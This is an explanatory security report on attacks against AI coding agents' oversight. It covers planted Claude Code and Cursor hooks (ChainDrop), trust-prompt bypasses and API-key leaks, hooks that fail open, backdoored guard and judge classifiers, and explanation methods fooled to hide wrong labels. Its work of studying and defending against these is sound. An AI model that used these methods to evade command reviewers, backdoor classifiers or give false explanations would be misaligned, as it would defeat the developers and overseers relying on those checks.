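*ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign of the same name, first reported by StepSecurity, in which attackers used stolen credentials to add files to other people's code repositories. One file was a Claude Code hook that ran at the start of each session, and another was a Visual Studio Code task that could run when a developer opened the folder. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recovered both from the repository of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. The attackers also kept a script that ran when someone installed an affected npm package.

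All of these led to the same malware, which searched for credentials, including those for GitHub, npm and cloud services. On GitHub's build servers, it also tried to read secrets from memory, where the masking that hides them in logs has no effect. Pillar analysed the files without running them, and it sells a product against this kind of attack. But the settings it published are short and readable, so readers can see what the hook starts.

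Malware running under the developer's account can read files and steal keys without a hook, but adding one makes the agent start the malware again in later sessions. The process then appears to come from a program the developer uses every day. New hooks can also take effect quickly, since Claude Code and Cursor normally watch their settings files and load changes without a restart.

A planted hook could also interfere with a genuine command reviewer. In Claude Code, it could not overturn the reviewer's "deny". But if the reviewer found no danger and returned nothing, the planted hook could return "allow" and skip the permission prompt that would otherwise appear. Claude Code also runs all hooks for an event in parallel, so the reviewer would receive the original command even if the planted hook was about to replace it, and could not stop the planted hook from starting. OpenAI says that one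 hook cannot stop another from starting in Codex either.

No published case shows attackers using a planted hook to approve an agent's actions.

### A hook inherited from a repository

Teams often store an agent's settings in the same repository as their code, so a new colleague who copies the project gets the same formatting rules and checks. But anyone who can change the repository can also change the commands that run on other people's machines, and reviewers may read a settings file less carefully than a program.

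Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, tested this on Claude Code for the security company Check Point. They created a project whose settings file contained a hook to open the calculator at the start of a session. When they opened the project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder and mentioned that it might run files with their permission. They clicked yes, expecting another prompt before the hook ran, but the calculator opened at once. An attacker could have used any other command.

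They then found two problems that did not require a click. Claude Code can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it starts some of these connections by running a command on the developer's machine. The repository's settings file could approve such a command in advance, so it ran before the developer could read the trust question. The same file could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent its first requests before the developer had answered the trust question, and each contained the developer's full API key. With a stolen key, an attacker could reach files that other members of the developer's team had stored with Anthropic.

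Anthropic fixed all three problems before Check Point published them on 25 February 2026:

| Problem | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after a vague trust question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning |
| MCP commands ran before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No MCP command runs before approval, whatever the repository's settings |
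| The API key went to a server chosen by the repository | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No API request before the user accepts the folder |

The last two changes closed a technical gap. The first depends on the user, because a repository's hooks still run once somebody accepts the warning, and ChainDrop later used this route. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the problems on their own systems and do not report attacks on real users.

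An inherited hook can also weaken a developer's command reviewer. In Claude Code, one setting turns off all hooks, and a project's value for it overrides the user's. A repository can therefore turn hooks back on for a developer who has turned them off. It could also turn off the developer's personal command reviewer, though this would turn off the repository's own hooks too.

Cursor ranks hooks by source, and when their answers conflict, the higher-ranked source takes precedence. A repository's hooks rank above the user's, so the rule, read literally, could let a repository's "allow" override a "deny" from the developer's own reviewer. Cursor gives no example of such a conflict, and users report that "allow" has little effect in practice, so this would need testing.

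Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a remote machine, run the repository's hooks but have no access to hooks in the developer's home folder. A hostile hook from the repository would therefore run, but a command reviewer in the home folder would not.

Not every harmful inherited hook is an attack. A colleague may have added one that approves all test commands because the prompts were annoying.

### Why a hook can survive the removal of its package

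Uninstalling a package deletes its folder, but not settings that the package's code or a person has written elsewhere. If the hook was written to the project's settings file, the agent keeps trying to run it, and the hook will work as long as the program it starts is still there.

The hook can also come back after it is removed. Singh warns about developers who delete the folder of installed packages but leave the malicious package in the lock file. If the registry still offers the package, the next installation follows the lock file and downloads it again, which restores the hook's file and runs the installation script a second time.

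Hooks in a repository spread through git. Once an attacker has committed the settings file, everyone who updates their copy of the repository receives the hook, including people who never installed the package. Removing the hook from one machine doesn't remove it from the other copies. An old branch or tagged release can still contain the hook after the team has removed it from the current version. Pillar found the malicious settings in keyv's tagged version 6.0.0.

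ChainDrop's files made a partial clean-up especially unreliable. Its Claude Code hook started a program in Visual Studio Code's folder, and its Visual Studio Code task started a copy of that program in Claude Code's folder. A developer who removed only the hook's entry would have left the Visual Studio Code task working.

The malware also installed a background service on Linux and macOS that checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. According to Fogel, the service may react when the owner revokes the token. Defenders therefore have reason to disconnect the machine and remove the service before they revoke the token, then revoke it quickly, because the attacker can use it to add the hook again.

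### When a hook fails

A hook can fail without any attack. Its script may crash, someone may have moved the file, or the service it calls may be offline. The host program must then handle an unchecked action.

In Claude Code, most hook failures leave the action subject to the normal permission rules. By default, Claude Code cancels most hooks after ten minutes, and a hook that times out does not block the command it was checking.

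A program reports how it ended with a number called an exit code, and by convention 1 means failure. Claude Code treats 2 from a hook as a refusal, but normally treats 1 as an error that doesn't block the command. A developer who follows the usual convention could easily write a safety hook that detects dangerous commands but doesn't stop them.

Anthropic added a setting in version 2.1.295 that blocks the action when a hook crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer. Developers have to turn it on, and it works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. The default also varies between computers. On Windows, some failed hooks block the action if Git Bash, a program for running shell commands, is absent, but let it proceed once Git Bash is installed.

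Cursor also lets actions through by default, and offers a similar setting for security hooks. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user describes writing a hook to stop the agent from uploading code. It worked for a simple command. When a longer command contained quotation marks, the hook copied the command into its answer without escaping them. The answer was to deny the command, but Cursor could not read it and ran the command. This was a bug in the user's script, but it matters for any reviewer, because an attacker who influences the command may also be able to influence whether the check works.

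An answer can also fail because the host program does not support it. In May 2026, Codex did not yet support "ask" from a hook that runs before a tool. It reported an error and carried on with the action. Cursor accepts "ask" from its general hook for tools but does not enforce it. A reply in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution returns permission* calls this a known bug that affects all shell commands, and recommends "deny" as the only reliable answer. In July, ragnoroct was still asking Cursor to make the other answers binding, in *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*. A command reviewer that works well in Claude Code could therefore lose its "ask" option in another product, without any change to its code.

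*Claude's Dependency Hook* shows why it matters whether a hook fails open or closed. It presents a script that checks npm packages before Claude Code installs them. The script recognises an installation command, extracts the package's name and requests a report from Socket, the company that attach-guard also relies on. It returns "deny" for critical problems and "ask" for serious ones, and otherwise allows the installation.

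The script also allows the installation if Socket's program is missing or the network times out, because its author did not want an outage at Socket to interrupt work. That is understandable for a personal project, since outages are probably more common than attempts to install a malicious package. But malware on the machine could remove Socket's program, or someone who controls the network could block the connection, and the next installation would go ahead unchecked.

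If the script failed closed, the same interruption would block every installation it recognises. The developer might lose an afternoon's work and switch the hook off, which would leave them with no check. On a build server that holds publishing credentials, a delay usually does less harm than a malicious package would. On a personal laptop, the script could return "ask" when Socket is unreachable and warn the developer that the package is unchecked. Work could then continue, but the developer might approve the prompt out of habit.

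Claude Code's setting for failed hooks would not affect this script. The script handles the missing service itself and then finishes normally, so Claude Code treats the hook as successful. Making the hook fail closed requires changing the script. The setting would also not affect a compromised hook that returns a valid "allow", because Claude Code would treat that hook as successful too.

Another weakness, relevant to the 2026 incidents, is that the script removes the version number before it contacts Socket. If the agent requests a malicious version of an otherwise good package, the report may describe a different version.

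### Trust prompts and managed hooks

All three products require some form of trust before they run a repository's hooks. In an interactive session, Claude Code runs no hooks from a settings file until the user trusts the folder or, in some cases, a parent folder. Because that decision applies to the folder, a hook added in a later update may run without another prompt. Cursor runs a project's hooks only in a workspace the user has trusted.

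In automated runs, where nobody is present to answer a trust prompt, Claude Code treats the folder as trusted and runs the repository's hooks. Anthropic advises developers to inspect an unfamiliar repository's settings files before such a run, or to turn hooks off for it. Turning hooks off also disables the developer's own command reviewer, because Claude Code cannot disable hooks individually.

Codex is stricter and requires the user to trust the project and then review each hook separately. It stores a cryptographic hash of the definition the user approved and skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. This would stop a ChainDrop-style hook added to a trusted project, unless the user approved it or started Codex with the option to bypass review.

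Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that runs in trusted projects before the user has typed anything. It notes that Codex's review covers a hook's definition but not the contents of the files the definition refers to. If the definition tells Codex to run a script called "review", an attacker can change the script without changing the definition, and the hash will still match. The review is therefore good at catching new hooks but poor at catching a compromised update to an existing safety tool. Datadog's researchers also ran repository code through a local MCP server and a program wrapped around git, neither of which went through the second review.

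In both Claude Code and Codex, a company's administrators can allow only the hooks they manage, and ordinary users cannot turn these off. This restriction blocks hooks from repositories and most plugins, so it would have stopped ChainDrop's hook for Claude Code, but not the task in Visual Studio Code or the npm script.

Managed hooks also fit Fogel's main recommendation, to enforce security from a place the repository cannot control. Fogel warns that a repository could replace or disable a safety hook stored inside it, or change when the hook runs. A command reviewer that the company installs outside the repository avoids this problem.

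A hook that an administrator has approved can still have a compromised dependency. Claude Code exempts plugins that the administrator has forced on from its hook restrictions, so a malicious update to one of them would run with the administrator's approval. Codex leaves the company to install and update the scripts behind managed hooks. Cursor can deliver a team's hooks itself and synchronises them every thirty minutes, which helps a company replace a faulty hook quickly, but an intruder who took over the administrator's account could send a hostile hook to the whole team just as fast.

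Even an intact managed hook does not intercept every action. In May, Codex's hooks intercepted only simple shell commands, and OpenAI described them as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary. Anthropic recommends the permission system over hooks for strict rules, because the filter that determines when a hook runs cannot always determine what a shell command will do. When it can't, Claude Code runs the hook anyway, which is safer than skipping it but leaves the decision to the hook's code.

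## Malicious classifier models

A hook passes on whatever label it receives, so even a well-protected hook package is of little use if the model behind it gives wrong labels. If the command reviewer relies on a guard classifier that the developer downloaded from a model hub, the download may contain hostile code that steals passwords or damages files. Or the files may contain no hostile code, but the weights make the classifier give a wrong label whenever a certain feature appears in the input. A safer file format, the best-known defence against hostile code in models, does not prevent these wrong labels.

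### What a model download contains

A developer who downloads a model receives a folder of files, which the hub calls a repository. The largest files hold the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Smaller files describe the model's structure and how to prepare text for it. A page called the model card explains what the model is for and how to use it.

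Developers have often saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and Python runs them while opening the file, so they can run before the classifier has labelled anything. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *MODEL-AS-A-TROJAN*, cite a 2024 report in which their employer, the security company JFrog, described malicious pickle files on public hubs.

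The safetensors format removes this opportunity because it stores the weights purely as data, so loading them runs no code. But Haryati and Zychlinski argue that many developers wrongly conclude from this that any model in the format is safe to run. The format only controls what happens when a program loads the weights. An attacker could still train a guard classifier to call certain dangerous commands "low risk" and save its weights in a safetensors file.

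The same problem arises with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. People share them because they are much quicker to download than a whole model. A hostile adapter could make a genuine guard classifier give wrong labels without changing its original files, so checking the original's hash would not reveal the problem. Haryati and Zychlinski also cite research showing that backdoored adapters spread when people merge models and upload the results. Someone who downloads a merged model may not know that the adapter was part of it.

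A chat template is a text file that arranges messages in the format the model was trained on. In a guard classifier, it may also contain the list of categories the model should flag. An attacker could remove a category from the list, or use the simple conditions that templates allow to add a misleading sentence to some inputs. The model would then mislabel inputs even though its weights were genuine. People can read a template, and comparing it with the publisher's copy would expose the change.

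| Part of the repository | What a hostile change could do | Does the safetensors format prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with pickle | Run code when a program loads them | Yes, if it replaces the pickle file |
| Setup script or custom model code | Run code when the developer starts it or allows it | No |
| Chat template | Change what the model reads | No |
| Adapter | Add hidden behaviour to a genuine model | No |
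| Weights saved as safetensors | Give wrong labels when a trigger is present | No |

### The fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026, attackers used a setup script to spread malware through an imitation of Privacy Filter, a safety tool from OpenAI. OpenAI had released the real tool on 22 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI describes it as a small open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that a program can remove it. People download it, like a guard classifier, to make other AI systems safer.

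Fifteen days after the release, the security company HiddenLayer identified a fake version on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the attackers used the same model name under an account called Open-OSS. They copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The instructions differed only in telling users to copy the repository to their computer and run a script.

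The loader script first displayed fake model-training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. The function instead turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could replace it without changing the repository, as in the guardrails-ai attack.

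On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a data-stealing program, which collected browser passwords and login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and selected files, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. HiddenLayer advised Windows users who had run any file from the repository to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step, so changing passwords is not enough.

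Users ran the script themselves, following the instructions. Loading the model's weights would not have started it, so a safer weight format would not have protected users. HiddenLayer analysed the loader and the malware but does not report whether the model in the repository could find personal information.

The attackers probably chose Privacy Filter because it was a newly released OpenAI model that many people were looking for, not because it was a safety tool. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. Their names referred to popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

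### Why the download figure is doubtful

The fake repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the numbers and noted that they were suspected to be inflated, but had no independent count.

The evidence of fake engagement is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Ordinary users are unlikely to choose such uniform names, so someone probably created the accounts in bulk.

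The evidence that download counts can be inflated is indirect. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts downloads on its own servers, using requests for certain files in each repository. An answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* adds that every request for such a file raises the count, including requests that only retrieve information about the file. Hugging Face also says that it does not remove repeated downloads by the same user. One person with a simple program could therefore raise the count many times without downloading the weights.

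A count of 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is about four requests a second, which one ordinary computer can make, so the count would have been easy to inflate. Whoever arranged the false likes had the same reason to arrange false downloads. The number of victims is unknown, but it must be smaller than the number of people who downloaded the repository, because the malware needed Windows and a user who started the script.

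The inflated popularity figures were probably part of the attack. A developer choosing between two guard classifiers may well take the more popular one, assuming that many other people have already checked it.

### Model names that change hands

The fake Privacy Filter used an address that only resembled the genuine one. An attacker would find it easier if the genuine address became available. Model hubs usually identify a model by an account name and a model name, and many programs download whatever is at that address. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, the new owner can put a different model there. Programs that still request the old address would then download the new files, even if nobody mistyped the address.

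Attackers can gain control of training data in a similar way. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in models that evaluate text, cites work by Carlini and colleagues on public data sets whose files are spread over many websites. Attackers can buy domains that have expired since a data set's release and put new content at the old addresses. A team that trains a guard classifier on such a data set may therefore download different examples from those its creators checked.

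Pinning protects against a change of ownership because the program accepts only the version whose hash the developer recorded. It would also detect an intruder's changes to the file on the hub's servers, provided the developer recorded the hash before the intruder made them. But if the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer first downloaded them, every later check would pass because the file hadn't changed.

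### What a backdoor is

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule that an attacker implants in a model. When a trigger is present, the model produces the attacker's chosen output, but it behaves as before on clean inputs.

To state this more exactly, let *f* be the classifier that honest training would have produced, and *g* the one the attacker publishes. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a target label *k*, such as "low risk". For any input *x*, let *A*(*x*, *t*) be the same input with the trigger added. The backdoor works well if two conditions hold:

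- *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for nearly all inputs *x* without the trigger
- *g*(*A*(*x*, *t*)) = *k* for nearly all inputs *x*, including those whose correct label is different

Researchers measure these conditions on test data. Suppose they have *n* inputs with the trigger, and *m* clean inputs *x* for which they know the correct label *y*:

- attack success rate = (number of triggered inputs for which *g*(*A*(*x*, *t*)) = *k*) ÷ *n*
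- clean accuracy = (number of clean inputs for which *g*(*x*) = *y*) ÷ *m*

For example, if a command reviewer labels 190 of 200 triggered commands "low risk", the attack success rate is 95%. If it labels 930 of 1,000 clean commands correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. An attacker wants a high success rate and the same clean accuracy the model would have had without the backdoor.

Papers differ in how they calculate clean accuracy. The formal definition by Tong and colleagues compares *g* with *f* rather than with the correct labels, so a backdoored classifier that always agreed with *f*, even when *f* was wrong, would score 100%. But their main experiments measured how often a model agreed with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. Clean accuracies from different experiments are therefore often not comparable, but the change within one experiment is still informative.

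Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add a trigger to some examples and give those examples the label they want the trigger to produce. The model learns its ordinary task from the rest. In the poisoned examples, the trigger is the only feature that consistently goes with that label, so the model learns to associate the two.

### From words to writing styles

Hidden Trojans in neural networks predate today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first, in 2013. Gu and colleagues later showed with BadNets that an attacker could distribute a backdoored image classifier and activate the backdoor after others had deployed it.

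Attacks on text classifiers followed. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists a 2020 attack by Kurita and colleagues among the early ones that used particular words or phrases to cause wrong labels. Spam and toxic-comment filters are text classifiers, so this research applied to safety tools well before anyone built guard classifiers for chatbots.

An unusual word is a fairly conspicuous trigger. Researchers have since used sentence structures and writing styles as triggers, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* mentions a backdoor activated by text that a particular model has paraphrased. A person reading such an input might not notice anything odd.

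Some triggers are not contained in any single input. *You Are the Trigger* cites one made of several short pieces spread over a conversation, and another that is fine-tuning itself, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples. The second is a problem for companies that download a guard classifier and fine-tune it to their own rules, because the original could pass all their tests and start to misbehave only after fine-tuning.

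### A backdoored guard classifier

Tong and colleagues mainly studied judges, models that grade other models' answers, but they also backdoored a guard classifier. They poisoned 10% of the training data for a small model from Meta's Llama family, which they call Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, so that it would label unsafe prompts as safe when the trigger was present.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning | Change |
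|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 45.03% | 82.87% | +37.84 points |
| Clean accuracy | 92.72% | 92.74% | +0.02 points |

The change in clean accuracy amounts to one more correct label in 5,000. A developer who compared the two versions on ordinary test data would have no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

The paper gives the attack success rate as 89% in the abstract, 82.9% and 83.9% in other passages, and 82.87% in a table. It does not explain the 89%. The table's figure is the safest to use, because the table also gives the rate before poisoning and 82.87% rounds to the 82.9% in the text.

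The attack success rate was 45% before anyone had poisoned the classifier, because the measure counts every triggered input that gets the label the attacker wants, even if the label is correct. Tong and colleagues give this explanation for their judges, which sometimes give an answer the top score even without a backdoor. They do not describe the guard's test data, but the published figures allow an estimate.

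The unpoisoned guard labeled 45% of the triggered prompts safe. If all of those prompts had been unsafe, every one of these labels would have been wrong, which fits poorly with the guard's accuracy of almost 93% on clean prompts. A mixture of safe and unsafe prompts would explain both numbers. If the trigger had no effect on the unpoisoned guard and its error rate was the same as on clean prompts, 7.28%, then between 38% and 52% of the triggered prompts were really safe, and most of the 45% were labeled correctly.

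Before poisoning, the guard labelled about 55% of the triggered prompts unsafe. Afterwards it labelled only about 17% unsafe, so the poisoning reversed at least 69% of the original "unsafe" labels. This is a serious failure for a safety tool, but an attacker using the trigger could still have been caught on up to three in ten of the prompts that the guard used to stop.

Someone who trains a classifier and publishes the checkpoint can easily poison 10% of the training data. An outsider who can only slip examples into someone else's data set would find that much harder. But Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier for biological harms, whether the training set contained about 8,000 examples or 33,000. Enlarging a data set may therefore give little protection.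 Checking its labels could help more, since a majority vote like ExpGuard's would probably remove many harmful examples that an attacker had marked as harmless.

### How much control the attacker needs

The experiments with judges show how the result depends on what the attacker can control. Tong and colleagues trained a judge based on the open model Mistral-7B to grade answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, whose answers were poor, to include the trigger in every answer. They then poisoned 10% of the judge's training data under three assumptions about the attacker's control, and had the judge grade answers to 80 questions. The table gives the results when the trigger was a rare word.

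| What the attacker controls | Realistic example | Average score before | Average score after | Share of top scores after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | Someone plants web pages that a developer later collects | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Their text and labels | A dishonest person labels data for the developer | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, labels and the choice of examples | Someone publishes a poisoned checkpoint | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

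GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers about 1.6 on average in all three cases, so the answers had not improved. The last row is the closest to a supply-chain compromise of a guard classifier. Whoever publishes a checkpoint controls the whole training process and doesn't depend on someone else collecting the right pages.

An attacker with full control could make the judge give the top score more than three-quarters of the time by poisoning 1% of the data. The attack also worked on judges based on Qwen and Llama models, though it was somewhat less effective on the Llama judge, which gave the top score in 78.75% of cases.

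Less conspicuous triggers did more damage to the judge's ordinary performance, which a careful tester could notice. When Tong and colleagues used a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger instead of a rare word, the attack success rates were still 62.5% and 87.5%. But the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 42.5% to 33.8% for the style and 25.0% for the sentence structure. With the rare word, it rose slightly to 45.0%. These figures come from only 80 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

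### Can a developer remove the backdoor?

Tong and colleagues tested three ways to remove or weaken the backdoor in judges, but did not test them on the guard classifier. They added worked examples with reasons to the judge's instructions, trained the judge further on clean data, or merged it with another model.

Merging averages the weights of two models that started from the same base model. Tong and colleagues merged a judge that graded single answers with one that chose the better of two answers. Both judges contained a backdoor, and averaging was meant to dilute its effect. The table shows the attack success rate for the rare-word trigger when the attacker had full control.

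| Defence | Judge grades one answer | Judge chooses between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Worked examples | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.25% | No result in the paper |
| Merging | 0% | 58.8% |

The abstract's claim that merging reduces the success rate to almost zero is true only for judges that grade one answer at a time. When the judge had to choose between two answers, the success rate after merging was still 58.8%, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. When the attacker in this test controlled only the text of the examples, merging raised the rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

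Like the first kind of judge, a guard classifier assesses one item at a time, so merging might work well for it, though these results are only weak evidence of that. Merging also requires a second suitable model built on the same base, which a developer who downloads a single guard classifier may not have. Further training needs clean, correctly labelled data, and in the experiment it reduced the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 45% to 35%.

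### A backdoor in a small decision model

Some applications, such as risk labelling, only need a model to choose from a fixed list of answers. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, does this and gives a probability for each answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined what a malicious supplier could do to a model of this type in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (October 2026). They had no access to Jev's training, so they used NanoJev, an independent open model with the same kind of output.

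The task was to route customer requests to billing, technical support or delivery, and the attacker wanted every request with the trigger to go to billing. Wang and colleagues trained NanoJev on 1,000 examples from this task and two others, plus 50 or 100 poisoned examples. For the other two tasks, they also included examples with the trigger and the correct label. This taught the model to react to the trigger only in the routing task, so a tester who happened to use the trigger in another task would probably see nothing wrong.

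The experiments used supervised training, which shows the model the desired answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for picking the correct answer. For the poisoned examples, the false answer earned the reward. The table shows how often requests with the trigger went to billing.

| Training method | Poisoned examples | Trigger: a rare word | Trigger: a well-known name |
|---|---|---|---|
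| Supervised | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| Supervised | 10% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 96.4% | 100% |

The original model sent only 2% of these requests to billing, so almost all the later successes were due to the backdoor. The same can't be said of the guard experiment, where the starting rate was 45%.

The poisoned models were also more accurate on clean inputs, scoring between 90.4% and 94.0% over all three tasks, compared with 84.0% for the original. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the additional training for these tasks and point out that the higher accuracy could encourage people to adopt a poisoned model. That is plausible, since a developer would naturally choose the more accurate one. However, they did not compare the poisoned models with one that had received the same training without poison, so the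 results don't show whether the backdoor itself reduced accuracy.

Sending a customer to the wrong department is much less serious than approving a dangerous command. To illustrate the risk to safety tools, Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud detector. It correctly sends a suspicious series of payments for review with a probability of 0.87, but with the trigger it decides against a review with a probability of 0.94. If a real classifier behaved like this, sending only uncertain cases to a person would not help, because the wrong decision would have a high probability. The experiment did not test a fraud detector or any other safety classifier, so its success rates don't predict how well the attack would work on one.

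The well-known name worked better than the rare word, but honest users may also mention it, and the classifier would then give wrong labels that the attacker didn't intend. Someone who investigated a few of these errors might notice that the name appears in all of them.

### From the laboratory to real use

The malicious pickle files and the fake Privacy Filter appeared on public hubs, while Tong, Bowers and Wang planted the backdoors in their classifiers themselves as part of experiments. These experiments show that such an attack is feasible, but not how many downloadable guard classifiers contain a backdoor.

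Counting known cases would not show how often guard classifiers are backdoored, because a backdoored classifier, like a package that changes only a few verdicts, does not need to contact a server, and its wrong labels look like ordinary mistakes.

An attacker would still have to get the trigger into the classifier's input. In the running example, the agent's command contains the address of a script on an unfamiliar website. An attacker who runs that website chooses the address, so they could put the trigger in it without access to the developer's machine.

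Attackers who can write part of the input may not need a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also tried prompt injection and related attacks on the unmodified models. Against Jev, two of the six attacks sent every support request to billing, but another succeeded in only 2.5% of cases. Against NanoJev, the six attacks succeeded in 57% to 73.5% of cases on the same task. The backdoor succeeded more often than this at both levels of poisoning, and its trigger was only a word or a name. The other attacks needed whole passages of misleading text, which a person or a filter is more likely to notice.

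## Wrong explanations

A backdoor that makes the classifier label a dangerous command "low risk" can often change the explanation that comes with the label too. A developer who reads the explanation may therefore still miss the mistake, because experiments show that people tend to believe false explanations.

### Explaining the action and explaining the label

An explanation of the action describes what a command does, for example "this command deletes a folder". An explanation of the label gives the reason for the rating, for example "rated high because it deletes files". In Anthropic's example of a Claude Code permission prompt, the description "Run the test suite" explains the action of the command "npm test". The reasons that Codex's Auto-review gives for its decisions explain the label.

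A developer who can read the command can check an explanation of what it does. An explanation of why the model assigned a label is harder to check because it is a claim about what happened inside the model.

An explanation can describe a command correctly but give the wrong reason for its rating. Suppose the reviewer model writes, "Rated low because it installs a missing component." The command may install that component, but the model may have chosen "low risk" because of a trigger in the web address.

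### Four combinations

The right label for the download command in the running example is "high risk". The table combines right and wrong labels with right and wrong explanations of the action.

| Label | Explanation | What the developer reads | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "High risk: downloads a program from an unknown site and runs it" | There is no error |
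| Right | Wrong | "High risk: deletes the project's old files" | The command, which contains no deletion |
| Wrong | Right | "Low risk: downloads a program from an unknown site and runs it" | The mismatch between label and explanation |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Low risk: installs a missing component from the project's own website" | The address in the command, if the developer knows the project's real one |

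A wrong label with a right explanation is the easiest error to notice. The developer can catch it without reading the command, as long as they know that running an unknown program is risky. An attacker who can control the explanation would therefore avoid this combination.

A wrong explanation can lead a developer to approve a dangerous command even when the label is right. For example, if the explanation is that the command will delete old files, a developer who has a backup might decide that losing them doesn't matter and approve it.

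When both are wrong, they support each other, and the developer has to look at the command itself to find the error.

Any of these combinations could come with a false reason for the label. Reading the command would not reveal that the reason is false, because the command doesn't show why the model produced that label.

### What has to be true for the explanation to help

The argument that a person can catch a wrong label by reading the explanation has three premises:

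1. The explanation comes from a source the attacker has not compromised.
2. The explanation reflects what produced the label.
3. The reader can check the explanation and does so.

If all three are true, the explanation for a wrong label gives its real cause, and the reader can see that it is a bad reason. A true explanation of what the action does can also help when the model's reasons are unknown, because the developer can judge the action directly. This still requires an honest source and an attentive reader.

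### When one source supplies both

Whoever controls the command reviewer's model or hook package can falsify both the label and the explanation. Getting the explanation from a second supplier's model would help against a backdoored classifier, but not against a hostile hook package that can rewrite both answers.

Codex's reviewer supplies the decision and the reasons for it. After a denial, the main agent may continue only if it can find a materially safer way. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. A compromised reviewer could deny a harmless command for a false reason that makes a worse command look safer. If the agent then proposed the worse command, the same reviewer could approve it.

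### Explanation methods that researchers have fooled

An explanation may not show what produced the label, even when it comes from separate, genuine software. Researchers showed this several years ago for methods that calculate which features of an input mattered most to a classifier.

LIME and SHAP are two such methods. They make many altered copies of an input, have the classifier label them, and fit a simple model to the results. Let *f* be the classifier and *g* the simple model. For an input *x*, both methods look for the *g* that minimises

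Σ [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² π(*x*′) + Ω(*g*)

The sum covers the altered copies *x*′. The weight π(*x*′) depends on how close a copy is to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. The explanation lists the features with the largest weights in *g* as the most important.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that the altered inputs these methods use often look unlike real data. They built a classifier that detected the difference and applied a discriminatory rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to inputs that looked altered. The explanation methods therefore mostly received outputs from the harmless rule.

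The discriminatory rule used only race, or only gender for the loan data. The table shows how often the attack removed this feature from first place in the explanation when the harmless rule used a single feature.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 communities and their crime rates | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

Classifiers built to fool SHAP followed the discriminatory rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME always followed it.

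Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, put the deception into the model's weights. They trained the model to reduce two errors at once:

(1 − λ) × (error in the label) + λ × (difference from the desired explanation)

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. For clean inputs, the desired explanation was the one the original model would have received. For inputs with the trigger, it was whatever the attacker wanted an analyst to see.

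Noppel and colleagues tested this on an Android malware classifier, using 129,728 apps. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The backdoored classifier labelled every malicious app containing the trigger as harmless. The explanation listed the ten features that supposedly mattered most, and 99.9% of these were innocent features they had chosen, such as permission to use the internet. An analyst who checked the list would have found those features in the app and might have accepted the label.

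On apps without the trigger, the classifier's overall score hardly changed, but the share of its malware warnings that were correct fell from 66% to 57% on average. A careful tester might therefore have noticed more false alarms.

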